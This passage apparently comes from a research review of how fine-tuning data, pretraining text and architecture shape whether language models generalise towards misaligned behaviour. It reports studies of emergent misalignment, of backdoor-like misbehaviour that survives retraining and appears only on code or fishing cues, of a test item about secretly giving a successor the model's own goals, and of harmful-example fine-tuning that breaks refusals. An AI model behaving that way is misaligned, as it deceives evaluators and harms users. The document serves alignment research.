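Zhang and colleagues could largely reconstruct how fine-tuning shifted the model's representations of unrelated test prompts from the 128 main directions of the shifts on training prompts. The reconstructed and true shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. If the model had learned a narrow rule, the two sets of prompts should have shifted in different ways. Test prompts whose original representations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also shifted more similarly to them.

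This suggests that the behaviour spreads because the model represents different prompts partly in the same way. A request for investment advice and a question about boredom both involve a user asking an assistant for help, so training that changes the response to one also changes the response to the other. The persona account is compatible with this, because the assistant's character is one thing all these prompts have in common. But the evidence comes from only three combinations of model, training data and test questions, and a correlation between overlap and shift does not prove that the overlap causes the spread.

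### How easily further training reverses the effect

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps, or 120 examples by their count, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, even though the advice was unrelated to code. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so it had apparently lost most of its broad misalignment while keeping more of the narrow habit.

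Other experiments cast doubt on how complete such a recovery is. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the second round. They conclude that response length, rather than content, largely explained the rapid recovery.

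Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They found that the models could pass the standard tests for misalignment and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. With a system prompt to format answers as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% and 43.3%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions well, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

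The Bayesian example helps to explain this. An assistant that is malicious about everything is unlikely to produce good conversations, so adding them counts against that solution. An assistant that is malicious only in certain contexts fits all the data. But the recipes do not show how far its malice extends within those contexts. The good data limited where the bad trait appeared, but the model again learned more than the examples contained. Its suggestions for making money in the maritime industry included stealing cargo from ships.

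### Does good behaviour spread too?

Evans expects that training a misaligned model to be highly ethical in one narrow domain would also improve its behaviour in others. GPT-4o's recovery after training on health advice is an example, but GPT-4o had behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, so the health training may only have uncovered good behaviour that was already there.

A stronger test is to start with an ordinary model and try to improve its behaviour. In *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, a report for a Harvard course on AI safety, students fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model on well-aligned answers about bioethics and tested it on environmental policy. Its average alignment score was 82.4 out of 100, against 77.6 for the original model. The students call this "emergent alignment" and describe the result as preliminary. The reported 95% intervals do not overlap,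 but they come from repeating the grading, not the training. Coherence also rose, from 81.8 to 84.9, so some of the improvement may reflect clearer writing.

Domingues and colleagues provide more evidence. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on good answers to the same prompts, so their results show the effect of swapping good and bad data in eight models. They report the average shift after each kind of training for four of the behaviours, where a negative shift is an improvement.

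| Behaviour | Shift after bad answers | Shift after good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |

Only deception improved noticeably. The original models were deceptive in 46% to 70% of the tests. For a model in the middle of that range, at 58%, the shift of −0.114 from training on good answers lowers deception to about 53%, and the shift of 0.429 from training on bad answers raises it to 76%. Training on good answers therefore multiplied the odds of honesty by 1.2, while training on bad answers divided them by 2.3.

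Fine-tuning on good answers sometimes makes a model worse too. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted human answers or the most downvoted. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Wang and colleagues saw GPT-4o become mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps on harmless human-written text, possibly because such text differs in style from the model's own writing, so learning it disturbs earlier safety training. The Harvard experiment fits this explanation, since training the model on answers it had regenerated itself improved both alignment and coherence.

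So far, there is only weak evidence that fine-tuning on narrow good data improves an ordinary model, and the measured effects are much smaller than those of bad data. This could mean that networks are biased towards bad behaviour, but there are two less worrying explanations.

One explanation is that a well-behaved model has little left to learn from good examples. It would already have given similar answers, so its errors are small and gradient descent barely changes the weights. Bad examples would therefore change the model more than an equal number of good ones. Rao and colleagues did observe smaller gradients on safe financial advice than on risky advice, though the difference in answer length may have contributed.

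The other explanation is that improvements near the top of a scale are hard to detect. If a model behaves well 99% of the time, its odds of good behaviour are 99 to 1. Bad data that divide those odds by 20 would raise the rate of misbehaviour from 1% to about 17%, while good data that multiply them by 20 would lower it to about 0.05%. The two changes in odds are equally large, but a test with 100 answers would easily detect the first and almost certainly miss the second. This cannot be the whole explanation for deception, where the models had plenty of room to improve. A fairer test would start from models that are equally far from good and bad behaviour, and use good and bad examples to which those models assign equal probability.

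### Why breadth helps in one case and harms in the other

If the medical training answers in the example with g and n are good instead of bad, the target is −2, and gradient descent ends at g = −0.198 and n = −0.02. The tendency to give bad answers on other subjects is then −1.98, so developers get good behaviour on subjects for which they wrote no examples. The same preference for changing g over n spreads both good and bad behaviour to other subjects, so developers benefit from it only if their data are reliable.

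Broad generalisation from narrow examples is less useful when the examples are good than it is harmful when they are bad. Evans notes that almost any kind of misalignment is bad, whereas developers want a particular kind of alignment and want it to be extremely reliable. If a billion people use a model each month, misbehaviour in one conversation in a thousand would affect many of them. He also mentions Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which he puts at 100 pages and which covers matters such as how to weigh ethics against what a user wants. A few thousand good medical answers might strengthen a model's general decency, but the model could not learn from them how its developers want it to settle such conflicts.

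## How much of the bias comes from pretraining data rather than from the network?

In the example with g and n, training mostly moved g because the model could already express a general trait strongly. A network with random weights has no such trait, so which solutions lie close to the starting point depends on what the network learned in pretraining. The pretrained weights may therefore be the largest source of inductive bias in fine-tuning.

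The pretrained model acts as a prior in reinforcement learning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a result called "RL's Razor", according to which on-policy reinforcement learning implicitly favours the policy closest to the original model in KL divergence. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives different answers.

Suppose a pretrained model answers a question honestly 6% of the time, with flattery 3% of the time, and uselessly otherwise. Raters reward honest and flattering answers equally and reject useless ones. Many policies earn full reward, but they differ in how far they are from the original model.

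| Policy after training | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| Always honest | log(1/0.06) ≈ 2.81 |
| Always flattering | log(1/0.03) ≈ 3.51 |
| Honest two times in three, otherwise flattering | log(1/0.09) ≈ 2.41 |

The closest policy keeps the original odds of 2 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the same odds if we condition the original probabilities on the answer being acceptable. If the pretrained model had instead been honest 3% of the time and flattering 6%, the same rewards would have produced a model that usually flatters. The balance between honesty and flattery therefore came from pretraining, while the raters' rewards removed the useless answers.

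*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies this reasoning to scheming. A model that has learned from its training text what an "AI assistant" is could fill in that character as either sincere or deceptive. The two would behave identically during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could not correct the wrong choice. The pretraining text supports both readings, since the actual chatbots in it mostly behave well, while its discussions of superintelligent AI focus on the risk that such an AI will behave badly.

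### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour. They define a model's "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours it draws from when prompted to act as a particular persona. To change this prior, they trained four models from scratch, each with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights, and varied the text about AI in their training data.

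The first model learned from 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. For the second, they used keywords to find documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining text, and replaced them with other documents. The third and fourth learned from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents included news articles, research papers and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

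The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own goals. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents about the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, but none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

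| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding good examples multiplied the odds of an aligned choice by about 8. The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the model had not just memorised answers to particular scenarios. But a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so the first model's 45% is only weak evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned. That model may not have learned a consistent pattern for how an AI acts.

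Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, reduced the effect without removing it. All four models received the same supervised fine-tuning on about 2 million conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse responses. Afterwards, the good examples still multiplied the odds of an aligned choice by about 3.5 compared with ordinary text, or about 5 when a system prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The safety data mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information. Data aimed at deception and power-seeking by the AI might have reduced the difference further.

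The model that had seen extra bad examples ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But models that saw the extra bad examples only in midtraining, or in a short stage after it, chose the misaligned option about 45% of the time after post-training, compared with 35% for ordinary text. Nobody has a good explanation for why the timing reversed the effect. Some of this may be chance, because each condition had only one training run.

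The good and bad examples also provide a version of the swap test. Before post-training, good examples throughout pretraining multiplied the odds of an aligned choice by 8, while bad ones divided them by only 1.3. In the short final stage, good examples multiplied the odds by about 90 and bad ones divided them by 3.4. In narrow fine-tuning, by contrast, bad data had the larger effect. The direction of the asymmetry depends on the kind of training, so it is hard to say that networks are biased towards good or bad behaviour in general.

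Other tests suggest that the change in the prior was fairly narrow. It made little difference to broad personality traits such as agreeableness, and old novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion worked much less well than documents about the test scenarios. Models can also score well without the special documents. OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, two ordinary open models of similar size, chose the misaligned option 17% and 15% of the time. They differ from Tice and colleagues' models in many ways, so the comparison does not show why they scored well.

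Further training affected the models much as Bayes' rule would suggest. Fine-tuning the post-trained models on multiple-choice questions and Python code left their misalignment rates roughly unchanged. A good character and a bad one are about equally likely to produce such data, so it should not change the odds between them much. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice made all four models broadly misaligned, and no pretraining condition consistently protected against this.

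### When the model sees the text

Tice and colleagues found that documents added late in training gave most of the benefit. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples in the final 1% of training brought the misalignment rate after post-training to 15%, close to the 13% for a model that saw ten times as many of these tokens spread throughout training. If late text works this well, developers can change an existing model's prior without repeating its pretraining.

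Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion for values. They added short comments to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on the text in light of a written constitution. They trained one model on these comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only in midtraining, then gave both the same post-training.

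The model trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution better and chose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, whereas the model given the comments late and the models given none favoured learning and creativity. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

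The advantage of early comments on risky dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion weights to 19 points in one with 3 billion. The larger model also saw five times as much text, so either its size or the extra text could be responsible. The benefits shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the character in the comments. Minder and colleagues think post-training has to attach the assistant to that character, a process they call "persona binding".

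Their early and late models learned from the same tokens, so a list of the training data would not predict the difference between them. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) finds that otherwise matched models can lose a fine-tuned behaviour by different amounts, depending on the last stretch of pretraining text they saw. A bias from pretraining therefore also depends on how the network learns from text in sequence.

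### The persona selection model

The most developed account of the pretrained model as a prior is *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting what people write requires some model of their beliefs and aims. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves.

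To predict the effect of a training example, we should ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its prompt, because training makes the Assistant more like that character. Emergent misalignment fits this account. So does a result in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states, since a person who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. Models can also learn about a character from description alone. After training on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, a model asked to play Pangolin answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies.

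Some of what assistants say also suggests that they borrow characters from pretraining data. When explaining why humans like sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has referred to "our ancestors". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Anthropic's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

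Studies of models' internals also suggest that post-trained models reuse much of what they learned in pretraining. Many features found in a pretrained model keep their meaning after post-training, and in one comparison fewer than 1% of features were new. Another study found a direction in the activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction exists before post-training, when it represents helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make the model look more reliant on them than it is.

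They also argue that deep learning probably has an inductive bias towards reusing what a network already has. They compare this with how evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for wings, flippers and hands instead of growing a second set. The argument is plausible, since reuse needs smaller changes to the weights, but the comparison is an analogy and they do not measure the bias.

Behaviour that no character would show is harder to explain on this account. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that the equation was true, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Certain meaningless strings of text make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a model that simulates the Assistant badly, like an author who makes a factual mistake in a character's lines. They may be right, but this explanation could cover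 almost any odd behaviour, so these cases do little to test the account.

A stricter version of the theory treats fine-tuning purely as conditioning, as in the example with honest and flattering answers. Marks and colleagues think this is too strong. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which the user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it dislikes. In one case, the model gave a probability of 88% to the result that selected the preferred task and 1% to the other. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model gave each result about 50%. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions about things other than what the Assistant says.

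A system can also deceive people without any of its characters lying. Suppose developers train a well-informed model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a liar, or to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, someone who studied each character separately would find only honest ones.

Marks and colleagues do not know how much behaviour their account leaves out. Networks trained by reinforcement learning from random weights can become superhuman at chess and Go without any personas to draw on, so enough post-training might give a language model goals that do not belong to a persona. It is unclear how much language models learn from scratch during post-training. In one study they struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in the pretraining data, but in another, small models seemed to acquire new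 chess skills.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that pretrained models predicted human responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, and that the gap grew across generations of Qwen models. This is a reason to be cautious about predicting an assistant's behaviour from an ordinary person's, though the Assistant could be a human-like character and still predict varied people's responses poorly.

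### From data to structure to behaviour

Characters are only one kind of structure that a network can learn from data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *You Are What You Eat*, that patterns in the training data shape the algorithms and representations that form inside a network, and that these determine how it generalises. They also argue that, with most alignment methods, developers change the data and hope the right structure forms, without a theory of how one leads to the other.

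They draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights can give the same function. It shows that a simple solution can win even if the intended one fits the data better. Let n be the number of examples, a the extra loss per example of the simple solution, and b the amount by which it is less complex. For a Bayesian learner with enough data, the log-odds of the simple solution over the intended one are roughly

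b·log n − a·n.

The measure of complexity here is low when many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well.

If a is 0.01 and b is 50, the log-odds in favour of the simple solution are about 360 with 10,000 examples, so the learner will almost certainly choose it. With 100,000 examples they are about −424, and the learner will almost certainly choose the intended solution. The two solutions are equally likely at about 54,500 examples. Developers could therefore write data that single out the intended behaviour and still get a simplified version of it because they had too few examples.

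In this formula, the complexity of a solution depends on both the network's weights and the distribution of the data, so the bias comes from the two together. The result concerns Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite small transformers that first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one, as the formula would suggest. In that case, though, the simpler solution generalised and the later one memorised.

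They consider the objection that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for most of machine learning. They reply that early engineers built steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics to run them safely at extreme pressures. The comparison is a reason to study the link from data to behaviour, but it doesn't show how strong that link is.

### What a different architecture contributes

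Tice and colleagues used one architecture throughout, so their experiment cannot show how a different network would have responded to the same text. Architecture does matter in other settings. In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) introduced "guidance", a method that transfers part of one network's bias to another.

A target network learns its task while a second network, the guide, processes the same inputs. The loss has two parts,

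task loss + Σ (1 − similarity),

where the sum runs over pairs of matching layers. Two layers are similar if they treat the same pairs of inputs as alike, even if their individual activations differ. The guide's weights never change. If those weights are random, the guide knows nothing about the task, so whatever it passes on must come from its architecture.

| Target network and task | No guide | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
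|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fully connected network, images | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| Wide fully connected network, images | 34.1% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| Convolutional network without shortcut connections, images | 70.0% | 78.9% | 68.2% |
| Recurrent network, copying a sequence | 14.4% | 23.3% | 42.6% |
| Transformer, parity | 72.0% | 78.5% | 70.4% |

For images, the table gives the share of tests in which the right label was among the network's top five guesses. The guides were convolutional networks with shortcut connections, a transformer for the copying task and a recurrent network for parity. An untrained image guide got fewer than 1% of labels right by itself, yet it raised the deep fully connected network's accuracy from 1.7% to 13.1%. In the third and fifth rows, only a trained guide helped, so the benefit there seems to have come from what the guide had learned.

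The target also took on some of its guide's error patterns. Subramaniam and colleagues trained one fully connected network with a convolutional guide and another with a transformer guide. The two targets' errors overlapped about as much as the two guides' errors did. This resembles a transfer of behaviour more than a rise in accuracy does, though the only behaviour involved is which images a network gets wrong.

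In another test, Subramaniam and colleagues removed the guide after 150 training steps, and the deep fully connected network still avoided the overfitting that normally ruins its performance. Part of an architecture's bias can apparently be stored in another network's early weights. Pretraining also changes the weights from which later training starts, so the same kind of bias might come from an architecture or from pretraining. But the networks were small, training stopped before convergence, and the guided fully connected networks were still poor at recognising images.

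Some researchers expect architecture to matter less as models grow. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mention the hypothesis that larger models converge on a shared internal structure, but only as a possibility, and they also cite evidence against it. Subramaniam and colleagues cite work in which standard similarity measures could not distinguish architectures by their internal activations.

Guidance narrowed the gap between architectures in task performance. With a trained transformer as its guide, a recurrent network's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell from 69 to 40, against 34 for the transformer. But two models can predict text equally well and still differ in how often they flatter or deceive. None of this work shows that larger scale shrinks architectural differences in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues compared how far the effects of bad fine-tuning data spread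 in eight models, but this can't settle the question either, because the models differed in their pretraining data as well as their design.

A direct test would be to train two architectures on the same pretraining text to the same loss, then ask both the questions that Tice and colleagues wrote. They put the cost of training one of their models at about $35,000, so training ten seeds of each architecture would cost roughly $700,000.

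## What changes when only the attention heads or only the MLP layers are trained?

Developers who fine-tune an existing model can choose which of its weights to train, though they cannot change its architecture or its pretraining text. Experiments so far suggest that training only the MLP layers teaches a model new tasks faster, and that training only the attention heads often does less damage to its other abilities. Neither finding shows which choice would produce a more honest model.

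### What each component computes

An attention head gives each position in the text a query, a key and a value. It computes these three lists of numbers by multiplying the position's entry in the residual stream, x, by three matrices:

query = xW_Q, key = xW_K, value = xW_V.

The score for an earlier position is the dot product of the current position's query and the earlier position's key, divided by a constant. The head turns the scores into shares that add up to 1,

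share of a position = e^(its score) / Σ e^(score),

and adds up the values in these proportions. A fourth matrix, W_O, writes the result into the stream.

Suppose a user states an opinion and then pastes in a document that contradicts it. As the model begins its answer, a head gives the opinion a score of 2 and the document a score of 0, so their shares of its attention are 0.88 and 0.12. If training changes W_Q and W_K so that the opinion's score falls to −2, the shares swap and the head takes most of its information from the document. Training W_V and W_O changes what the head copies but not the shares. For example, the head might still copy the subject of the opinion but not which side the user is on.

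In many current models, an MLP layer computes

hidden units = φ(xW_gate) × (xW_up), output = hidden units · W_down,

where φ is a smooth non-linear function and × multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, describe W_gate and W_up as detecting features and W_down as writing them back into the stream. All the numbers in x come from one position. If no head has brought the document's content to the current position, the MLP layers there cannot use it, however developers train them.

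Depending on the training data, training only the heads or only the MLP layers could reduce or increase flattery. Heads-only training could reduce it by stopping the model from reading the user's opinion when it writes an answer. MLP-only training could reduce it by leaving the opinion in the residual stream but stopping it from affecting the answer. The two models might then differ on a new request, such as to explain where the document and the user disagree, because only the MLP-trained model still has the opinion available.

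### A bias towards few inputs

Theorists have proved that attention suits functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2026) studies the task of recognising which texts of L tokens contain a signal. In those texts, R tokens contain a signal of strength θ, at places that vary from text to text, and everything else is random noise. For long texts and a fixed R, a linear classifier can do this without error only if θ grows faster than √L. For a simplified attention head, growth in proportion to log L is enough. With 10,000 tokens, √L is 100 and log L is about 9.

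A rough calculation shows the source of the difference. A classifier that averages all the tokens shrinks the signal to θR/L but the noise only to about 1/√L, so the ratio of signal to noise is about θR/√L. A head can instead give a token with the signal a score of about θ. Because shares depend on the exponential of the score, that token counts for as much as all L noise tokens together once θ is near log L. Barnfield and colleagues also prove that two steps of gradient descent are enough for the head to start picking out the signal. They cite Edelman and colleagues' result that the capacity of attention models with bounded weights grows only logarithmically with the length of the text, which suggests a strong bias towards functions of few tokens.

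In the two-weight program, a bias of this kind would favour (2, 0) and (0, 2) over (1, 1). The program would then follow one input, but the bias would not determine whether that input was truth or flattery. The theorems also compare attention with classifiers that take in the whole text at once, whereas an MLP layer in a transformer works on one position at a time. They are therefore of little use in choosing between training the heads and training the MLP layers of a pretrained model.

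### Unequal numbers of weights

A standard block of width d has four d × d matrices in its attention layer, or 4d² weights. Its MLP layer has a d × 4d matrix and a 4d × d matrix, or 8d² weights. *Attention Is Not All You Need* (Gerber, 2025) gives the ratio as 8 to 3, but leaves out the attention output matrix, W_O. In many current models the difference is larger. One language model that Zhu and colleagues trained has 822 million weights in its attention layers and 5.7 billion in its MLP layers, about seven times as many. If MLP-only training has a larger effect on such a model, that may simply be because it changes more weights.

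Using LoRA at the same rank for both components doesn't give them the same number of trainable parameters. An adapter of rank r on a matrix with m rows and n columns has r(m + n) parameters. In a standard block of width d, the attention layer therefore has 8dr and the MLP layer has 10dr, so a rank of 40 on the heads matches a rank of 32 on the MLP. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads need about twice the rank of the MLP layers to match their parameter count.

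The learning rate can also favour one kind of layer. Gerber trained small transformers from scratch with and without MLP layers, and found that settings that worked for the standard design made gradients vanish in models with fewer MLP layers. Even with better settings and about the same number of weights (322 million), the best model without MLP layers had a loss of 4.50 on a collection of books, compared with 4.26 for the standard design. However, each design had only one training run, and removing MLP layers is very different from freezing them, since frozen layers still contribute to the model's output.

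### Learning the training task

The most careful direct comparison is in *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in 2025. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on instruction-following examples with several choices of adapter, and tried a range of learning rates for each. Heads-only LoRA with 0.25 billion trainable parameters did clearly worse than MLP-only LoRA with 0.24 billion, and training both together was no better than training the MLP layers alone. The ranking was the same for a larger Qwen3 model, for a small set of reasoning examples, and for reinforcement learning on maths problems.

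These experiments measured prediction loss and correct answers to maths problems. They did not test how the models behaved outside the training domain.

The explanation that Thinking Machines offers for the gap is also useful for thinking about behaviour elsewhere. Let g_i be the list of slopes of example i's log-probability with respect to every weight. A small training step of size η on example j moves the weights by ηg_j, so it changes the log-probability of example i by about

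η(g_i · g_j).

The dot product is a sum over all the weights, so we can split it into a part from the attention layers and a part from the MLP layers. The MLP part is usually larger because those layers have more weights. Freezing them removes that part, and the model learns more slowly.

However, a model that learns slowly under one training method may still generalize broadly from what it learns. In the following invented example, developers take one training step on a medical question and then check the model's answer to an unrelated question about money.

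| Weights trained | Change on the medical question | Change on the money question | Second change divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLP layers only | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

After one step each, MLP-only training has changed the answer about money twice as much as heads-only training. If the developers continue heads-only training until both models have learned the medical answer equally well, it is heads-only training that has changed the answer about money twice as much. Which method changes that answer more therefore depends on whether they match the number of steps or the training loss. For small changes to the weights, researchers could predict which method would spread a given behaviour further by measuring the real dot products before training.

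Other comparisons of task performance mostly agree with Thinking Machines. The developers of peft, an open library for this kind of fine-tuning, ran a quick check with matched numbers of trainable values. Their *Method comparison* reports 48.2% test accuracy for adapters on the attention layers and higher accuracy for adapters on the MLP layers. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) describes training a single layer by trying random changes to its weights. MLP-only training scored 62.5 on one task and 86 on another, compared with 37.5 and 85 for attention-only training, but the number of trained weights was not matched. In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026), MLP-only LoRA did about as well as LoRA on all layers on most tests of mathematical reasoning.

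Sources disagree somewhat about whether attention or MLP layers matter more. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work from 2025 that found attention layers more important than MLP layers for fine-tuning on downstream tasks. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) attributes about 65% of each layer's importance to the MLP in early layers, 55% in middle layers and 60% in late ones, with attention accounting for the rest. Since the MLP has about two-thirds of the weights in a standard block, these shares are close to what we would expect if every weight mattered equally.

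### Effects on other abilities

Zhu and colleagues compared the two choices in models that accept both images and text. They fine-tuned the models on five skills in turn, including counting objects, identifying birds and reading clocks, then tested them on eight benchmarks that the training did not cover, such as questions about charts and documents. The table gives the average gain on each new skill just after training on it, then the change on the other benchmarks after all five skills, in percentage points.

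| Weights trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | +24.9, −0.6 | +28.3, −7.7 | +16.1, +0.6 |
| MLP only | +31.1, −15.7 | +34.9, −16.3 | +17.7, −10.9 |
| MLP without W_down | +30.5, −2.1 | +28.0, −8.7 | +16.8, −4.6 |

All three models lost much less on other tasks with attention-only training. This might be because they changed fewer weights and learned less, since each model had the same learning rate for both choices. But Qwen2.5-VL learned almost equally well either way, and the two choices still differed by 11.5 points on other tasks. The last row is also hard to explain by the number of trained weights alone. With W_down frozen, LLaVA-OneVision still had about 3.8 billion MLP weights to train, more than four times as many as in its attention layers, and it lost only 2.1 points.

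The researchers think the models had picked up a habit of answering in the format of the latest training data, rather than forgotten how to do the other tasks. After MLP-only training on counting, one model described a picture by writing "There are 2 photos in the photo". The researchers measured this habit by how much probability a model gave to number words while captioning ordinary images. Across methods and stages of training, models that gave number words more probability did worse on the other benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.84. Training the model on a different skill restored some of the lost performance.

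This resembles emergent misalignment. If bad behaviour spreads as the counting format did, fine-tuning only the attention heads on insecure code should produce less broad misalignment than fine-tuning only the MLP layers. This is a guess, because an answer format and a malicious character may spread through a network in different ways.

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2024) found much less difference between the two choices in an older experiment, reported in *TAIA*. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B with LoRA on medical or mathematical data and tested it on general knowledge, medicine and maths. They also tried training both components and then discarding the changes to one of them. The scores are averages over six tests.

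| Trained | Changes kept | After medical data | After maths data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Both | Both | 33.4 | 40.6 |
| Heads only | Heads | 35.1 | 38.9 |
| MLP only | MLP | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Both | Heads | 44.4 | 44.3 |
| Both | MLP | 39.1 | 43.1 |

Heads-only and MLP-only training gave almost the same averages, and both left the model worse than before. The heads did better only when Jiang and colleagues trained both components and then kept the changes to just one. They suggest that the heads learn better when the MLP layers can change with them, even if developers later discard the MLP changes. Zhu and colleagues used different models, data and training methods, so it is unclear why heads-only training protected other abilities in one experiment and not the other.

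The weight changes fit the idea that MLP training adds more new material than attention training does. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning changes attention matrices mostly along directions the pretrained matrices already use, while more of the change to MLP matrices lies in new directions.

Dividing the model into heads and MLP layers may also be too coarse. In LLaVA-OneVision, freezing W_down while training the rest of the MLP affected performance on other tasks more than switching from that setup to training the heads did. Matrices within an attention layer also differ. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) studies simplified attention models trained on linear regression. On a task unlike the training task, training only the value matrix preserved more of the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt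 than training all the weights did.

### Training on harmful and safe answers

Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 very harmful examples and measured how often it then complied with harmful requests. It complied 84.6% of the time with all the changes, and 8.3% with only the changes to the attention layers. After a different attack, which used ten examples to give the model a new identity, discarding the MLP changes lowered the rate from 93.3% to 30.8%.

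These effects on safety-relevant behaviour are large, but they do not show that attention layers favour good behaviour. The researchers did not test the reverse, discarding the attention changes and keeping the MLP ones, and removing either set of changes might undo much of the harm. Discarding the MLP changes after training also differs from training only the heads, which would then have to fit the harmful examples by themselves and might learn more of the harmful behaviour.

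Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained reasoning models in the opposite direction, to refuse harmful requests. For a model with 14 billion weights, MLP-only LoRA gave about the same trade-off between safety and reasoning ability as LoRA on both the MLP layers and the attention heads. Training only W_up did better than training the whole MLP layer, while training only W_gate or only W_down did worse. Training the heads as well therefore added little, but this comparison doesn't show what the heads could have learned alone. The safety tests used new harmful requests, so they measured the trained behaviour and not a broader trait.

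### Where emergent misalignment is in the network

In 2025 researchers produced emergent misalignment by training a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix, the W_down of one MLP layer. With a rank of 1, LoRA's matrix B is a single column b and A is a single row a. If h is the list of hidden units in the MLP layer, the adapter adds

(a · h)b

to the stream. It can therefore write in only one direction, with a strength that depends on the text, much like a steering vector that turns itself up and down. A post called *emergent misalignment on a budget* reports similar behaviour in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct after LoRA training on one layer. Steering vectors extracted from the adapters reproduced only part of it.

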